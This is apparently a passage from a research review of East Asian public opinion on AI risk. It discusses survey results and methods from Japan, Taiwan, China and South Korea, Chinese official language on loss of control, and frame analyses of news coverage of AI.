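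People who thought AI better than humans at following rules were more likely to expect unforeseen risks. Tanibe used multiple regression to estimate this link while holding the other traits constant. A person one standard deviation above average in seeing AI as a rule-follower would score about 0.23 standard deviations higher on expecting unforeseen risks (coefficient 0.229). The effect is modest. If this view were unrelated to the other traits, it would account for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.229² ≈ 0.05), and the whole model accounts for 11%.

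Tanibe suggests that people imagine a rule-following machine meeting a situation its rules don't cover and doing something harmful because it can't adapt. People who thought AI made few mistakes expected slightly fewer unforeseen risks (−0.093), which fits this explanation. AI safety researchers have long discussed a similar fear, that a system will carry out an instruction to the letter with results nobody wanted. Because this differs from the fear of a machine that rebels, a survey question about a "rogue" AI could easily miss it.

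The correlation might also arise because some people tick the middle box throughout. If most people lean toward agreement on both questions, those who do this would score lower than others on both, and this alone would produce a correlation. This could explain why respondents with the same image of AI also thought it more likely that hackers would steal the data that companies collect to train AI (0.198) and that someone would leak it by accident (0.258), though neither has much to do with whether AI follows rules. The near-zero link with unemployment (0.033) counts somewhat against this explanation, because the same habit should probably have produced a correlation there too.

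Respondents also rated nine ways in which companies might use or lose data, on separate scales from 1 to 5 for how likely each was and how bad it would be. They thought it most likely that companies would train AI on what users type into chatbots (3.86), and they also minded this least (3.20). As Tanibe points out, pollsters who ask only whether people see a "risk" cannot tell whether people expect something or disapprove of it. The same problem could affect questions about catastrophe, though few people would be indifferent to one.

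Respondents also leaned towards developing a single system that could do many kinds of intellectual work, Tanibe's plain description of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The average rating was 3.58 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for AI that explains its decisions and 3.29 for AI that makes moral judgements. The question mentioned no dangers, so the result is weak evidence that people would accept AGI after hearing the arguments against it.

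Tanibe warns that the respondents were panel volunteers. About 35% had used generative AI, compared with 26.7% in the ministry's figures, so the percentages may overstate how favourably people view AI. But the links between answers are less likely to be a result of the skewed sample.

### Knowledge and concern

"The Dark Side of AI", a Japanese research project, surveyed 1,377 members of the public online in December 2023. According to the project's conference abstract, *Public perceptions of AI's risks and benefits*, people who knew more about AI expected more benefits from it but were neither more nor less concerned about its risks. Enthusiasm about AI and calm about its risks therefore don't seem to be the same attitude. The project surveyed another 1,200 members of the public and 500 professionals a year later, but the abstract gives findings only for 2023.

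Tanibe's results are similar. People who said they knew a lot about AI were about as likely as others to expect unforeseen risks. People with more general scientific knowledge expected them more often (0.123), while people to whom AI felt familiar expected them less often (−0.110). As AI becomes more common in Japan, this vague unease could therefore fade among people who get used to it and grow among those who learn more about science.

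In the 2023 "Dark Side" survey, three quarters of respondents said they did not know the meaning of any of seven terms, including "generative AI" and "deep learning". In Tokyo that same month, Yoneyama and colleagues found that 53% of respondents said they knew of generative AI and 42% of deep learning. But knowing of a term is easier than knowing what it means, and Tokyo is not typical of Japan, so many people who answered broad questions about AI in 2023 probably had little idea of what the technology was.

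### False information, weapons and friends

As in South Korea, answers are much more negative when a poll names a harm that people can cause with AI. In a poll by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, 91% of respondents in Japan feared that AI-generated false information could be used to manipulate people (Ziegler 2026, *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen*). People who use generative AI also named the spread of false information among their concerns in a recent Cabinet Office survey, according to 小岩井.

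The Living Library's *Octagon Measurement* summarises an older online study in Japan that compared attitudes to several uses of AI and found high anxiety about its use with weapons. This is one of the few Japanese results on a use that could kill many people. The study measured ethical concerns, though, so a respondent could object strongly to AI weapons without expecting them to cause a catastrophe.

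In the Jiji survey, 24.9% thought that more advanced AI would replace their friends and family. The share was about 30% in every age group under 60. If people aged 60 and over made up two fifths of the sample, only about 16% of them would have agreed. Respondents who expected this did not necessarily fear it. In the communications ministry's white paper, 10.9% said they already regarded generative AI as a friend, though the largest group called it a machine or tool.

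### Support for rules in Japan

Nearly 70% of people in Japan favoured regulating AI development in an April 2023 poll by the news agency Kyodo, cited by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (Ogawa, 2024) combined interviews with companies, group interviews with citizens and a survey. Both companies and citizens widely accepted that rules should be stricter where the risks are greater. That principle is easy to accept, but deciding which systems count as high-risk is harder.

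Expecting little benefit from AI could itself make people more likely to support rules. Mr Sato would lose little if safety tests delayed the next chatbot by a year, so he might support them without being afraid of anything. His daughter would give up more but has a stronger reason to. A poll that asks only whether they favour regulation would record the same answer from both. Their answers might differ if the rule threatened something they valued, such as better medical care for him.

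### Taiwan's national survey

The most detailed figures for Taiwan are in *The Public's Perceptions and Usage of AI in Taiwan* (Huang, 2025), a presentation hosted by the National Development Council, the government's planning agency. Huang, a professor of public administration at National Chengchi University, describes a telephone survey of 1,171 adults (838 by landline, 333 by mobile phone) on 19–27 May 2025. Unlike the two Japanese surveys, which covered people aged 20 to 69, it included people over 70, who made up about 16% of the sample. Huang weighted the results to match the population.

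Interviewers described AI as technology that helps with everyday tasks, such as answering questions or recognising voices, and named ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Copilot as examples. They gave both sides of the argument before each question about attitudes, which should make people less likely to simply agree. The table leaves out people who gave no answer, about 9–12% of the sample depending on the question.

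| Question | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI bring more benefits or more risks? | 56.6% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| Is AI trustworthy? | 67.9% | 6.3% | 25.8% |
| Does AI improve or reduce the quality of life? | 82.6% | 4.1% | 13.4% |
| Does AI improve or reduce the quality of government services? | 64.8% | 2.4% | 32.8% |

In Taiwan, 885 respondents said that AI improves the quality of life, but only 595 said that its benefits outweigh its risks. At least 290 people, a quarter of the sample, therefore said the first without saying the second. Some of them may have given no answer on risks. Others are probably like Mr Sato's daughter, who finds AI useful but thinks it could also do serious harm. Only 2% of respondents said that AI brings nothing but risks.

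The interviewer's description of AI must have influenced some answers. About 118 respondents had never heard of AI, and at least 18 of them must have answered the question on quality of life, given how many people answered it. They must have relied mostly on what the interviewer had just told them about chatbots and voice recognition. Like Gallup's definition of AI, this description probably also kept people from thinking about loss of control.

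#### Differences between groups

Overall, 45% had used AI, and 7% used it almost every day. Use fell with age, from 85% of people in their twenties to 43% of those in their fifties and 7% of those in their seventies. About 91% of people with a graduate degree had used AI, compared with 8% of those who had left education after junior high school.

Younger people were more likely than older people to see benefits in AI and to think it improves life, but trust in AI did not differ significantly between age groups. Many older people in Taiwan seem to expect less from AI without distrusting it more, so they may be more like Mr Sato than like someone who fears AI. More educated people were more positive on every question, including trust.

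Men and women used AI about equally often, but men were slightly more positive about its benefits and trustworthiness. On the five-point scale for benefits and risks, men averaged 3.45 and women 3.30. Attitudes differed even less between Taiwan's six largest municipalities and the rest of Taiwan, although 48% of people in those municipalities had used AI, compared with 39% elsewhere. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people are pessimistic about AI mainly because they haven't tried it, since a nine-point gap in use is too small to shift the averages much.

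### Whether people in Taiwan see AI as a danger from China

China threatens Taiwan militarily, so Taiwanese people might think of dangerous AI mainly as a weapon another state could use. None of Huang's questions mentions China. We found no Taiwanese poll on AI-made disinformation, Chinese AI models or AI in war, though such polls may well exist in Chinese.

Huang's survey offers weak evidence that people in Taiwan don't think of everyday AI mainly as a Chinese threat. The interviewers named DeepSeek, a Chinese model, between two American ones, and only about a quarter of respondents called AI untrustworthy. One would expect a higher figure if people saw AI mainly as a Chinese threat. But respondents may not have noticed the name, or they may trust ChatGPT and distrust DeepSeek. The most negative answers were about Taiwan's own government services, which about a third of respondents expected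 AI to make worse.

If people in Taiwan expected AI to help China black out the island or paralyse its hospitals, that would still count as belief in AI catastrophic risk, even though they feared another state. Questions about a rogue AI that nobody can shut down would miss this fear, because the AI used in such an attack would be doing what its operators wanted. Quinnipiac found that more Americans were concerned about people misusing AI than about AI acting by itself. The difference could be larger in Taiwan, and a poll there would need to ask separately about misuse by criminals, by Taiwan's own government and by China, and about AI acting on its own.

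### Japan and Taiwan on the four attitudes

| Attitude | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 91% fear manipulation through false information made with AI (Ziegler) | No figure found for general worry |
| Risk belief | 21% thought a rogue AI likely in 2025 (Ipsos); 65.8% expect unforeseen risks of any size (Tanibe) | No evidence found on catastrophe; 21.4% see more risks than benefits (Huang) |
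| Priority | Between 40% and 56% wanted preventing extinction to be a global priority in 2023 (Deltapoll) | No evidence found |
| Policy support | Nearly 70% favoured regulating AI development in 2023, with no cost named (Sasakawa Peace Foundation) | No evidence found |

The two surveys can be fairly compared only on their ratio of positive to negative answers, which was similar, at 2.8 to one in Tanibe's and 2.6 to one in Huang's. In the South Korean science ministry's 2024 poll, the ratio was three to one. Taiwan's share of positive answers was higher than Japan's (56.6% against 46.0%), mostly because fewer people there chose the middle answer. That could be a difference in opinion, but people may also find it easier to pick a middle answer on a screen than to give one to an interviewer. The questions and age ranges also differed, so the similar ratios can't prove that opinion is the same,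 but they make it doubtful that people in Japan are much more hostile to AI than their neighbours.

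## Optimism and support for state control in China

Large majorities in China are optimistic about AI and also want the state to regulate it. In Britain and the United States, support for rules usually goes with doubt about the people in charge of AI. Dreksler and colleagues found that the British and American publics generally favour regulation but have only low to middling trust in companies, and often not much more in governments. Chinese respondents may instead want rules because they think rules make AI safe enough to be optimistic about.

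### How optimistic Chinese adults are

Gallup's 93% is the highest of several similar results. The table adds figures from the New York Times article *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), the Asterisk magazine essay *China's Last Bus*, and *Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025), a news report on a poll by the communications firm Edelman.

| Survey | What respondents said | China | United States |
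|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos data in Stanford's AI Index, cited by Asterisk | AI is more beneficial than harmful | over 85% | under 45% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, cited by The New York Times | AI's benefits outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| The same survey, cited by Asterisk | Willing to trust what AI systems produce and share information with them | 73% | 52% |
| Edelman, November 2025 | Trust AI | 87% | 32% |

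The gap between the two countries ranges from 21 to 55 points, depending on the question. The first two questions are almost the same, but Ipsos asked about the "drawbacks" of products and services, while the other survey mentioned "risks". The second wording seems to have produced less favourable answers in both countries, perhaps because "risks" suggests more serious problems than "drawbacks" does.

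*China's Last Bus* argues that questions like these can't separate enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. In the late 1990s, China's state enterprises laid off more than 24 million workers, and many people concluded that the only way to survive such a change was to join it early. Someone with that outlook could tell a pollster that AI is beneficial but mean that, like learning English, it is something they can't risk missing. The essay cites figures of 95% for willingness to accept AI and 49% for belief that it will replace jobs. If both come from the same respondents, at least 44% hold both views.

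The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) quotes a packaging designer in Zhejiang, Ma Yong, who fits this description. Ma is worried because clients now make their own mock-ups with AI, and sees no option but to keep learning to use it. Ma would presumably still say that AI is useful. The argument is persuasive about work, where a person who ignores AI may lose income. It is less persuasive about Edelman's finding that more than seven in ten Chinese respondents expected AI to help with problems such as climate change and mental illness, since nobody falls behind by doubting that.

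### Rules as a reason for confidence

Ms Park, the hypothetical translator in Busan, wants safety tests because she doesn't trust AI companies. By contrast, parents in China told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys and teaching tools because they believed the government would not permit anything harmful. For them, regulation is a reason to feel safe using AI, much as inspection is for food, so supporting it doesn't mean they dislike AI.

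If people want rules because they distrust AI, optimists should want fewer of them, but if rules give people confidence in AI, optimists should want them at least as much as everyone else. No published survey of the general Chinese public compares optimists with pessimists on this question. But at least 65% of the elite students whom Corvino and Li surveyed must have both expected more good than harm from AI and supported regulation (80 + 85 − 100).

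Two groups with very different levels of optimism can also support regulation at almost the same rate. Corvino and Li compare the students' 85% with an estimate of 82% among US adults in a November 2022 poll by Harris and MITRE. But the American figure depends on the wording. When Monmouth University asked in January 2023 about a federal agency to regulate AI, 55% were in favour.

People in China may also be less likely to think that regulation means giving up progress. The government that writes the rules also wants AI to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to The New York Times. People who hear about both policies from the same officials have little reason to expect the rules to slow AI down. This would explain why most of the students supported regulation while only about a third supported a pause.

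The Chinese state also promotes this connection. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, repeats the 69% figure and suggests "stronger legal safeguards" as one cause, along with AI's everyday usefulness and long experience of rapid change. Xinhua has an obvious interest in that explanation and offers no evidence for it, but the explanation matches what the parents said.

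People who trust the state do not always follow its advice. In 2026, thousands of people queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite repeated official warnings about its security. *China's Last Bus* treats this as evidence of a frenzy that the government can't steer. The queues could also result from trust in the state, if people assume that it would have banned anything truly dangerous. In that case, strong support for regulation might make people less careful.

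It is also unclear which rules people have in mind. Chinese companies must block politically sensitive content and keep users from becoming dependent on AI companions, among other things. A mother might want the second rule and have no opinion on the first, but researchers would see only that she answered yes when asked whether the government should regulate AI.

### Chinese and German respondents compared

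*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, a study by Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, looks more closely at how people form an overall view of AI. The researchers analysed answers from 60 people from China and 52 from Germany. Each participant saw a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. They rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them, how useful it would be and how good or bad they found it overall. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100.

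| Average rating | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 12 | 22 |
| Personal risk | 4 | 18 |
| Benefit | 22 | 7 |
| Overall value | 20 | −12 |

The difference in likelihood could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. The two groups therefore expected roughly the same future but judged it differently.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression to estimate how the overall value of a statement depended on its risk and benefit. With ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and leaving out a small interaction term, the results were:

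China: value = 0.103 − 0.463 × risk + 0.484 × benefit

Germany: value = −0.103 − 0.337 × risk + 0.715 × benefit

The Chinese participants gave risk and benefit about equal weight, while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk. This is no evidence that the Chinese participants were optimistic because they ignored risk. They may have given risk more weight than the Germans did, but the difference between the two risk coefficients (0.126) is about as large as its standard error (0.120), so it could easily be due to chance.

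The first number in each equation is the value that participants gave to a statement with neutral risk and benefit. It is positive for China and negative for Germany. To see how much this matters, put the average Chinese ratings into the German equation:

−0.103 − 0.337 × 0.035 + 0.715 × 0.215 ≈ 0.04

The Chinese participants gave an average value of 20, and the Germans gave −12. If the Germans had seen the same risks and benefits as the Chinese participants but still weighed them in their own way, their average would have been about 4. Different views of risk and benefit therefore account for about half of the 32-point gap, and other factors account for the rest.

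Brauner and colleagues suggest that trust in government may explain the remaining difference, because earlier studies found that people who trust their government tend to be more positive about AI. They also cite research that found more support for government control of technology in China than in Germany. Both points fit the idea that rules create confidence. But the researchers did not measure trust in government, only trust in other people, which was the same in both groups. A tendency to give higher ratings on any scale could also explain part of the remaining difference.

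#### Limits of the samples

The participants aren't representative of either country. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and asked them to pass the survey on, and one Chinese graduate student did much of this recruiting among friends, colleagues and family. Of the Chinese participants, 41 were women and 16 were men, the median age was 28, and 38% had a master's degree or a doctorate. The questionnaire recorded country of origin, so some of the Chinese participants may have been living in Germany.

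Brauner and colleagues argue that people who answer as a favour take more care than people who answer for a small payment, and that their main findings combine many ratings. More ratings per person do reduce noise, but they don't make a sample of one graduate student's friends representative of China's population.

The results for single statements are much weaker. The study contains 6,414 ratings across 71 statements and five questions (one of which the researchers left out of the analysis). Each statement therefore has about 18 ratings per question, of which around ten are Chinese. If one Chinese respondent moved from one end of the scale to the other, the Chinese average for that question would shift by 20 points.

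Asked about AI that humans can no longer control, the German participants gave a risk of 70 and the Chinese participants gave 7. The low Chinese rating may not show indifference to losing control of AI, because some of the Chinese participants were probably rating AI in general rather than the event in the statement. They rated AI that flies aeroplanes as riskier (21), gave AI that "divides society" a risk of −29, and gave AI that threatens their own careers a benefit of 29.

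Other results also suggest that the two groups differed less than the averages imply. They scored almost the same on the positive items of a standard questionnaire about AI in general (4.34 for China and 4.32 for Germany). An earlier comparison by Sindermann and colleagues, cited in the study, found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but were no less afraid of it.

### How far the answers can be trusted

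#### Online panels and office workers

Surveys of the Chinese public often reach only part of it. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 93% of employees in China intentionally use AI at work. That figure is hard to believe when hundreds of millions of people there work on farms, building sites and assembly lines, so the sample probably contained far too many office workers. A 2026 survey by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, described by The Star, was similarly skewed. It covered fields such as IT, finance, trade and services, and 91% of respondents said their industry had already introduced AI.

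A skewed sample can't easily explain the whole gap with the United States. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Even if those respondents represented only half of Chinese adults, the national figure would fall to the American 35% only if almost nobody in the other half agreed.

#### Preference falsification and list experiments

Respondents may also hide what they think. The New York Times reports that posts about self-driving car crashes have drawn wide attention online before censors removed them, and that state media have compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement. People who notice this could decide that optimism is the safer answer, even in an anonymous survey.

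A list experiment lets researchers estimate how many people hold a view without learning whether any particular person does. They randomly split respondents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I prefer tea to coffee", and reports only how many are true of them. The second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to keep AI under control".

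Suppose the first group reports agreeing with an average of 1.8 statements and the second with 2.4. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in the extra statement shown to the second, so about 60% of respondents must agree with it (2.4 − 1.8 = 0.6). If 85% agree when an interviewer asks directly, about 25% seem to be saying something they don't believe.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 0.9), the margin of error on the 60% is about 8 points, compared with 3 or less for a direct question. Reducing it to 3 would take nearly 7,000 people per group. The method also doesn't protect anyone who agrees with all four statements, because answering "four" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore need a set of harmless statements that few people would endorse in full.

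In China, list experiments have found much less support for the regime than direct questions have. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support by 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points. The overstatement was greatest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and several of those groups are common on online panels. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments.

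Part of such a difference may come from the method. Respondents who skim a longer list can miss a statement, which would make support look lower than it is. But respondents who doubt that any survey is anonymous may still answer cautiously when given a list.

There is no known list experiment about AI in China. Simply subtracting 25 points from every Chinese figure would be a mistake, because expressing a favorable view of AI is not the same as declaring political loyalty, but the subtraction is useful as a severe test. It would reduce the 69% to 44%, still above the American 35%, and Edelman's 87% to 62%, almost twice the American figure. Concealment and a skewed sample could together eliminate the smaller gap. If the 44% applied to only half of Chinese adults and 26% of the other half agreed, the national figure would match the American 35%.

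Chinese respondents do express worry about AI, sometimes in surveys run by state organizations. *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018) reported that 76.3% of respondents in a survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent Research saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy. The result is old, and respondents may have felt free to complain because they were thinking of companies, but it is still evidence against the idea that the Chinese public gives only positive answers about AI.

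Concealment is therefore probably a bigger problem when a question involves the government's competence. "Could AI escape human control?" is about technology, but "Could the Chinese government stop it?" is partly about the Party. A list experiment would be most useful for the question about the government and for testing the claim that people support state control of AI.

Researchers in China have begun to study how the source of information affects fear of AI. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 with 635 adults from the online panel Wenjuanxing. The experiment varied whether an AI risk was visible and whether the information came from the government, scientists, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. Comparing the government's effect with the scientists' would help test whether official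 reassurance works. But each of the 12 versions had about 53 people, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

#### A state broadcaster's poll

On 15 July 2026, China's state media published a poll about the benefits of AI by CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel. The Korean edition, CRI's *(CGTN 여론조사) 보편적 혜택과 선의, AI의 진정한 혜택* (2026; roughly, "Universal benefit and goodwill, the true benefits of AI"), introduces the subject with concerns about biased algorithms and invasions of privacy. Given CGTN's usual method, the poll is not evidence of Chinese or world opinion.

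In June 2026, CGTN (2026) polled internet users about AI in the media. It published the poll in English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, but not Chinese, and received 7,438 votes within 24 hours. In March, CGTN collected 8,723 responses in the same way. Although the samples are large, the respondents came across a Chinese state outlet's poll and chose to take part, so nobody knows which population they represent.

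The questions can be as one-sided as the sample. In March, 84.9% agreed that China's commitment to openness, cooperation and "win-win outcomes" in technology would create more opportunities for the world. Someone who supports scientific cooperation but has doubts about China would have trouble answering. In June, 91.1% wanted laws on the use of AI in the media. Such laws may well be popular, but this poll isn't good evidence that they are.

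The July poll also appeared two days before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech there, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua covered the speech in *Working together to advance AI for the positive* (2026), whose headline continues with "for good and for humanity", close to the title of the poll. The poll is better evidence of the message the Chinese state wanted foreigners to hear that week than of what anyone thought about AI. The problem is that CGTN's voters select themselves. State involvement alone doesn't make a survey useless, as CCTV's unflattering result on privacy shows.

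### "Existential risk" in official and expert language

The usual Chinese term for existential risk is *shengcun fengxian* (生存风险), literally "survival risk". In *Existential Risk*, a commentary for the SOAS China Institute in London, Gittings (2025) finds that the term appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research, such as a long newspaper review of the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Most people in China have probably never used it. *Shengcun* is also an everyday word for getting by, so survey respondents might think the term refers to rent and wages.

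Official documents do discuss threats to civilisation. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a proposal for a "global community of shared future". Its preface describes immense crises, known and unknown, and in the English version calls the survival of human civilisation "an existential issue". Gittings notes that the Chinese word is *xianshi* (现实), meaning "actual" or "realistic". The English text therefore sounds closer to foreign writing on existential risk than the original does, although both versions concern whether civilisation can survive.

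Later commentary on the document rarely took up that question. Gittings reviewed the 2024 issues of six leading Chinese foreign affairs journals and found only a few articles that dealt with such global dangers, all briefly. But those journals are not the first place to look for work on AI, and Gittings counts AI and climate change as the two great risks to which China is paying serious attention.

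Chinese leaders more often talk about control when they discuss AI. Xi has told the Party's leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times. The phrase could cover an AI system that nobody can stop, but also mass unemployment or chatbots that weaken the Party's hold on power. The government has begun to address the last two dangers. The Party would consider a system out of control if it obeyed its users but ignored the censors, though AI safety researchers would not.

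Some Chinese scientists are more explicit. Zeng Yi, who works on AI safety in Beijing, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and his Tsinghua University colleagues Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* with foreign researchers. The paper, published in Science in 2024, warns of "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI systems.

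Zeng and Xue also spoke by video link at a meeting in the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them to discuss the dangers of runaway AI with two researchers based in the West. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes the meeting in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026) and similarly argues that advanced AI whose aims differ from people's could threaten humanity's existence.

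All of these warnings were addressed at least partly to foreigners, and they are not evidence of how many people in China agree. The closest wording in domestic sources is often gentler. In *Steering AI Toward Good and Strengthening the Foundations of Global Governance*, a People's Daily article about a forum at the Shanghai conference, Huang Xiaohui (2026) asks how people should "coexist" with machines that begin to think. This question is about living well together, and it leaves open whether people could switch the machines off.

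Official concern about control could nevertheless make it easier to survey people about catastrophe. Since Xi's warning, respondents can say that AI might escape human control without contradicting the leadership. Pollsters could avoid the term *shengcun fengxian* (existential risk) and ask in plain words about *shikong* (失控, losing control) and *renlei miejue* (人类灭绝, human extinction). They would need to specify who loses control of what, because a respondent who hears only "AI out of control" might think of a driverless taxi.

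## How news media and online communities present AI catastrophe

South Korean newspapers mostly treat AI as an economic story. The main studies of their coverage have no category for threats to humanity, so they can't show how common articles about such threats are. In autumn 2026, Korean outlets reported warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, but the most prominent people in those reports were foreign. Studies from Taiwan and China describe news coverage full of national pride, and there is little evidence about coverage in Japan.

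### How researchers count frames

A frame is the angle from which a text presents an issue, such as economic race, job loss or threat to humanity. The media scholar Robert Entman, quoted in *No Permanent Friends or Enemies* (2019), defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient. Newspapers can frame the same event differently. If a researcher left an AI company and warned that its products could kill everyone, one newspaper could lead with the warning, another with the effect on the company's share price, and a third with a call for new laws.

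In *Frame Analysis of News Reports on AI*, Choi and Cho (2024) hand-coded articles from 11 South Korean national dailies, reading each one and assigning it to a category. They found 1,157 articles with "AI" in the headline from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 30 June 2023. They took every third article, then removed duplicates and articles they couldn't open, which left 338. To build their categories, they summarized each article in one sentence and then grouped the sentences.

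Two coders classified the same 40 articles to check that they understood the categories in the same way. Choi and Cho measured agreement with Holsti's formula:

agreement = 2M / (N₁ + N₂)

Here M is the number of articles on which the coders agree, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers each coder classified. If they agree on 36 out of 40, the result is 72/80, or 0.9. The formula does not correct for chance agreement. Two coders who assigned categories at random, in the proportions Choi and Cho found, would agree about 35% of the time.

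A topic model is a program that groups texts by their wording, which makes it practical to study far more of them. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, used one on 56,468 Korean articles that mentioned "generative AI" between January 2023 and June 2024. The articles came from 115 outlets and appeared on Naver, the country's largest web portal. (Portals and search engines matter more in South Korea than elsewhere, since 69% of people there get news through them, compared with 33% across 46 countries.)

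Kim and Jung split the articles into about 1.8 million sentences. Their model converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped sentences with similar numbers. It then picked out the words unusually common in each group, and the researchers named the groups.

These groups are topics, not frames, so sentences about Samsung's chips could end up in the same group whether the writer was celebrating profits or warning that the economy depends too much on chips. Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen dealt with this by using a topic model to map AI coverage in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020, and then identifying the frames by hand.

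### South Korean newspapers

The table shows how Choi and Cho classified the 338 articles.

| Main frame | Headline | Body of the article |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the economy and industry | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Law and policy | 13.9% | 17.8% |
| Effects on society, culture and education | 12.1% | 13.3% |
| Human interest or conflict | 20.4% | 12.1% |
| Introduction to generative AI | 3.8% | 2.1% |
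| Other | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Choi and Cho have no separate categories for jobs, ethics or threats to humanity. They treat job creation and job losses as an economic effect, and an article about extinction could have gone under society, law or conflict. Only 25 of the articles (7.4%) took a negative view in the body, so few can have argued that AI threatens humanity. But an article that simply reported somebody else's warning would probably have counted as neutral, as 91% of the articles did.

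On 29 March 2023, in the middle of the study period, AI researchers and well-known businesspeople including Elon Musk publicly called for a pause in AI development. Choi and Cho compared the coverage before and after that date. The share of articles about law and policy rose from 14.3% to 19.8%, and the share about human interest or conflict rose from 7.1% to 15.1%. Choi and Cho think the warning prompted journalists to write more about legal safeguards. But the share about effects on society fell from 16.7% to 11.3%, which is surprising if the warning led to more coverage of danger.

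Chance could also explain these changes. The published counts give a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that differences at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time even if nothing had changed. The article reports a p-value below 0.01, which doesn't match its own counts. The evidence for a change in headlines is somewhat stronger, with a p-value of about 0.03. The sample also contains about twice as many articles a day after the warning as before it, so the number of articles about AI's effects on society grew even though their share fell.

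Business is just as prominent in Kim and Jung's larger collection. The six biggest topics were companies' use of AI, robots, new products such as Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company results, and investing in shares. Together these topics contain only 11.6% of the sentences, so they don't show what most of the coverage was about. The search term was "generative AI", so the collection would leave out an article about superintelligence that never used that phrase.

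Kim and Jung also compared each topic with 22 risks of generative AI from earlier research. They turned the description of each risk into a list of numbers and calculated its cosine similarity to the topic:

similarity = A · B / (|A| |B|)

A and B are the two lists. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The closest match in the news was cybersecurity (0.576), followed by misuse (0.558). The cybersecurity score measures how closely the wording of one news topic resembled the description of that risk, not the share of articles that mentioned it, so articles promoting security software could also raise the score.

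None of the 22 risks is extinction. The closest is "governance", which includes problems with human control over AI's behaviour and ranked fourth in news coverage. But its description also covers incompatible systems and scattered data, so its ranking is little evidence that journalists were writing about loss of control. The South Korean government's guidelines on generative AI gave most weight to leaks of sensitive information and to false answers.

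National averages also don't show differences between newspapers. PsyPost's *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* describes research by Mikyung Chang of Korea University on two of South Korea's most prominent papers, one conservative and one progressive. South Korean readers' impressions of AI may therefore depend partly on which paper they read.

### Taiwan, China and Japan

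*When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, a master's thesis on Taiwanese news (Kung, 2026), analysed 988 articles about generative AI from ETtoday, Liberty Times Net, United Daily News and Economic Daily News. It found that the coverage had become optimistic, with a strong national element. Journalists often linked AI to Taiwan's competitiveness and industrial strengths because the island makes so many of the world's advanced chips. This resembles the South Korean emphasis on Samsung and SK Hynix, and in both places the growth of AI benefits large local employers.

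The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Van Noort, which found that state-aligned media in China stressed national pride and optimism and rarely framed AI as a risk. Xi Jinping has warned that AI must not spiral out of control, but journalists can report even this warning as a sign that the leadership is managing the risk, which might reassure readers.

Comparable counts for Japanese newspapers are hard to find, and international studies don't provide them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how journalists in six countries prioritise AI risks, but none is in East Asia. Other studies cover more countries but include only articles in English.

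### How much English-language news is about extinction

Extinction is a minor subject in English-language news as well. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported harms and to sort those harms into categories. Of these articles, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9% mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights, and 7.2% mentioned existential risks. The articles that mentioned existential risks made up less than 3% of all the AI articles collected.

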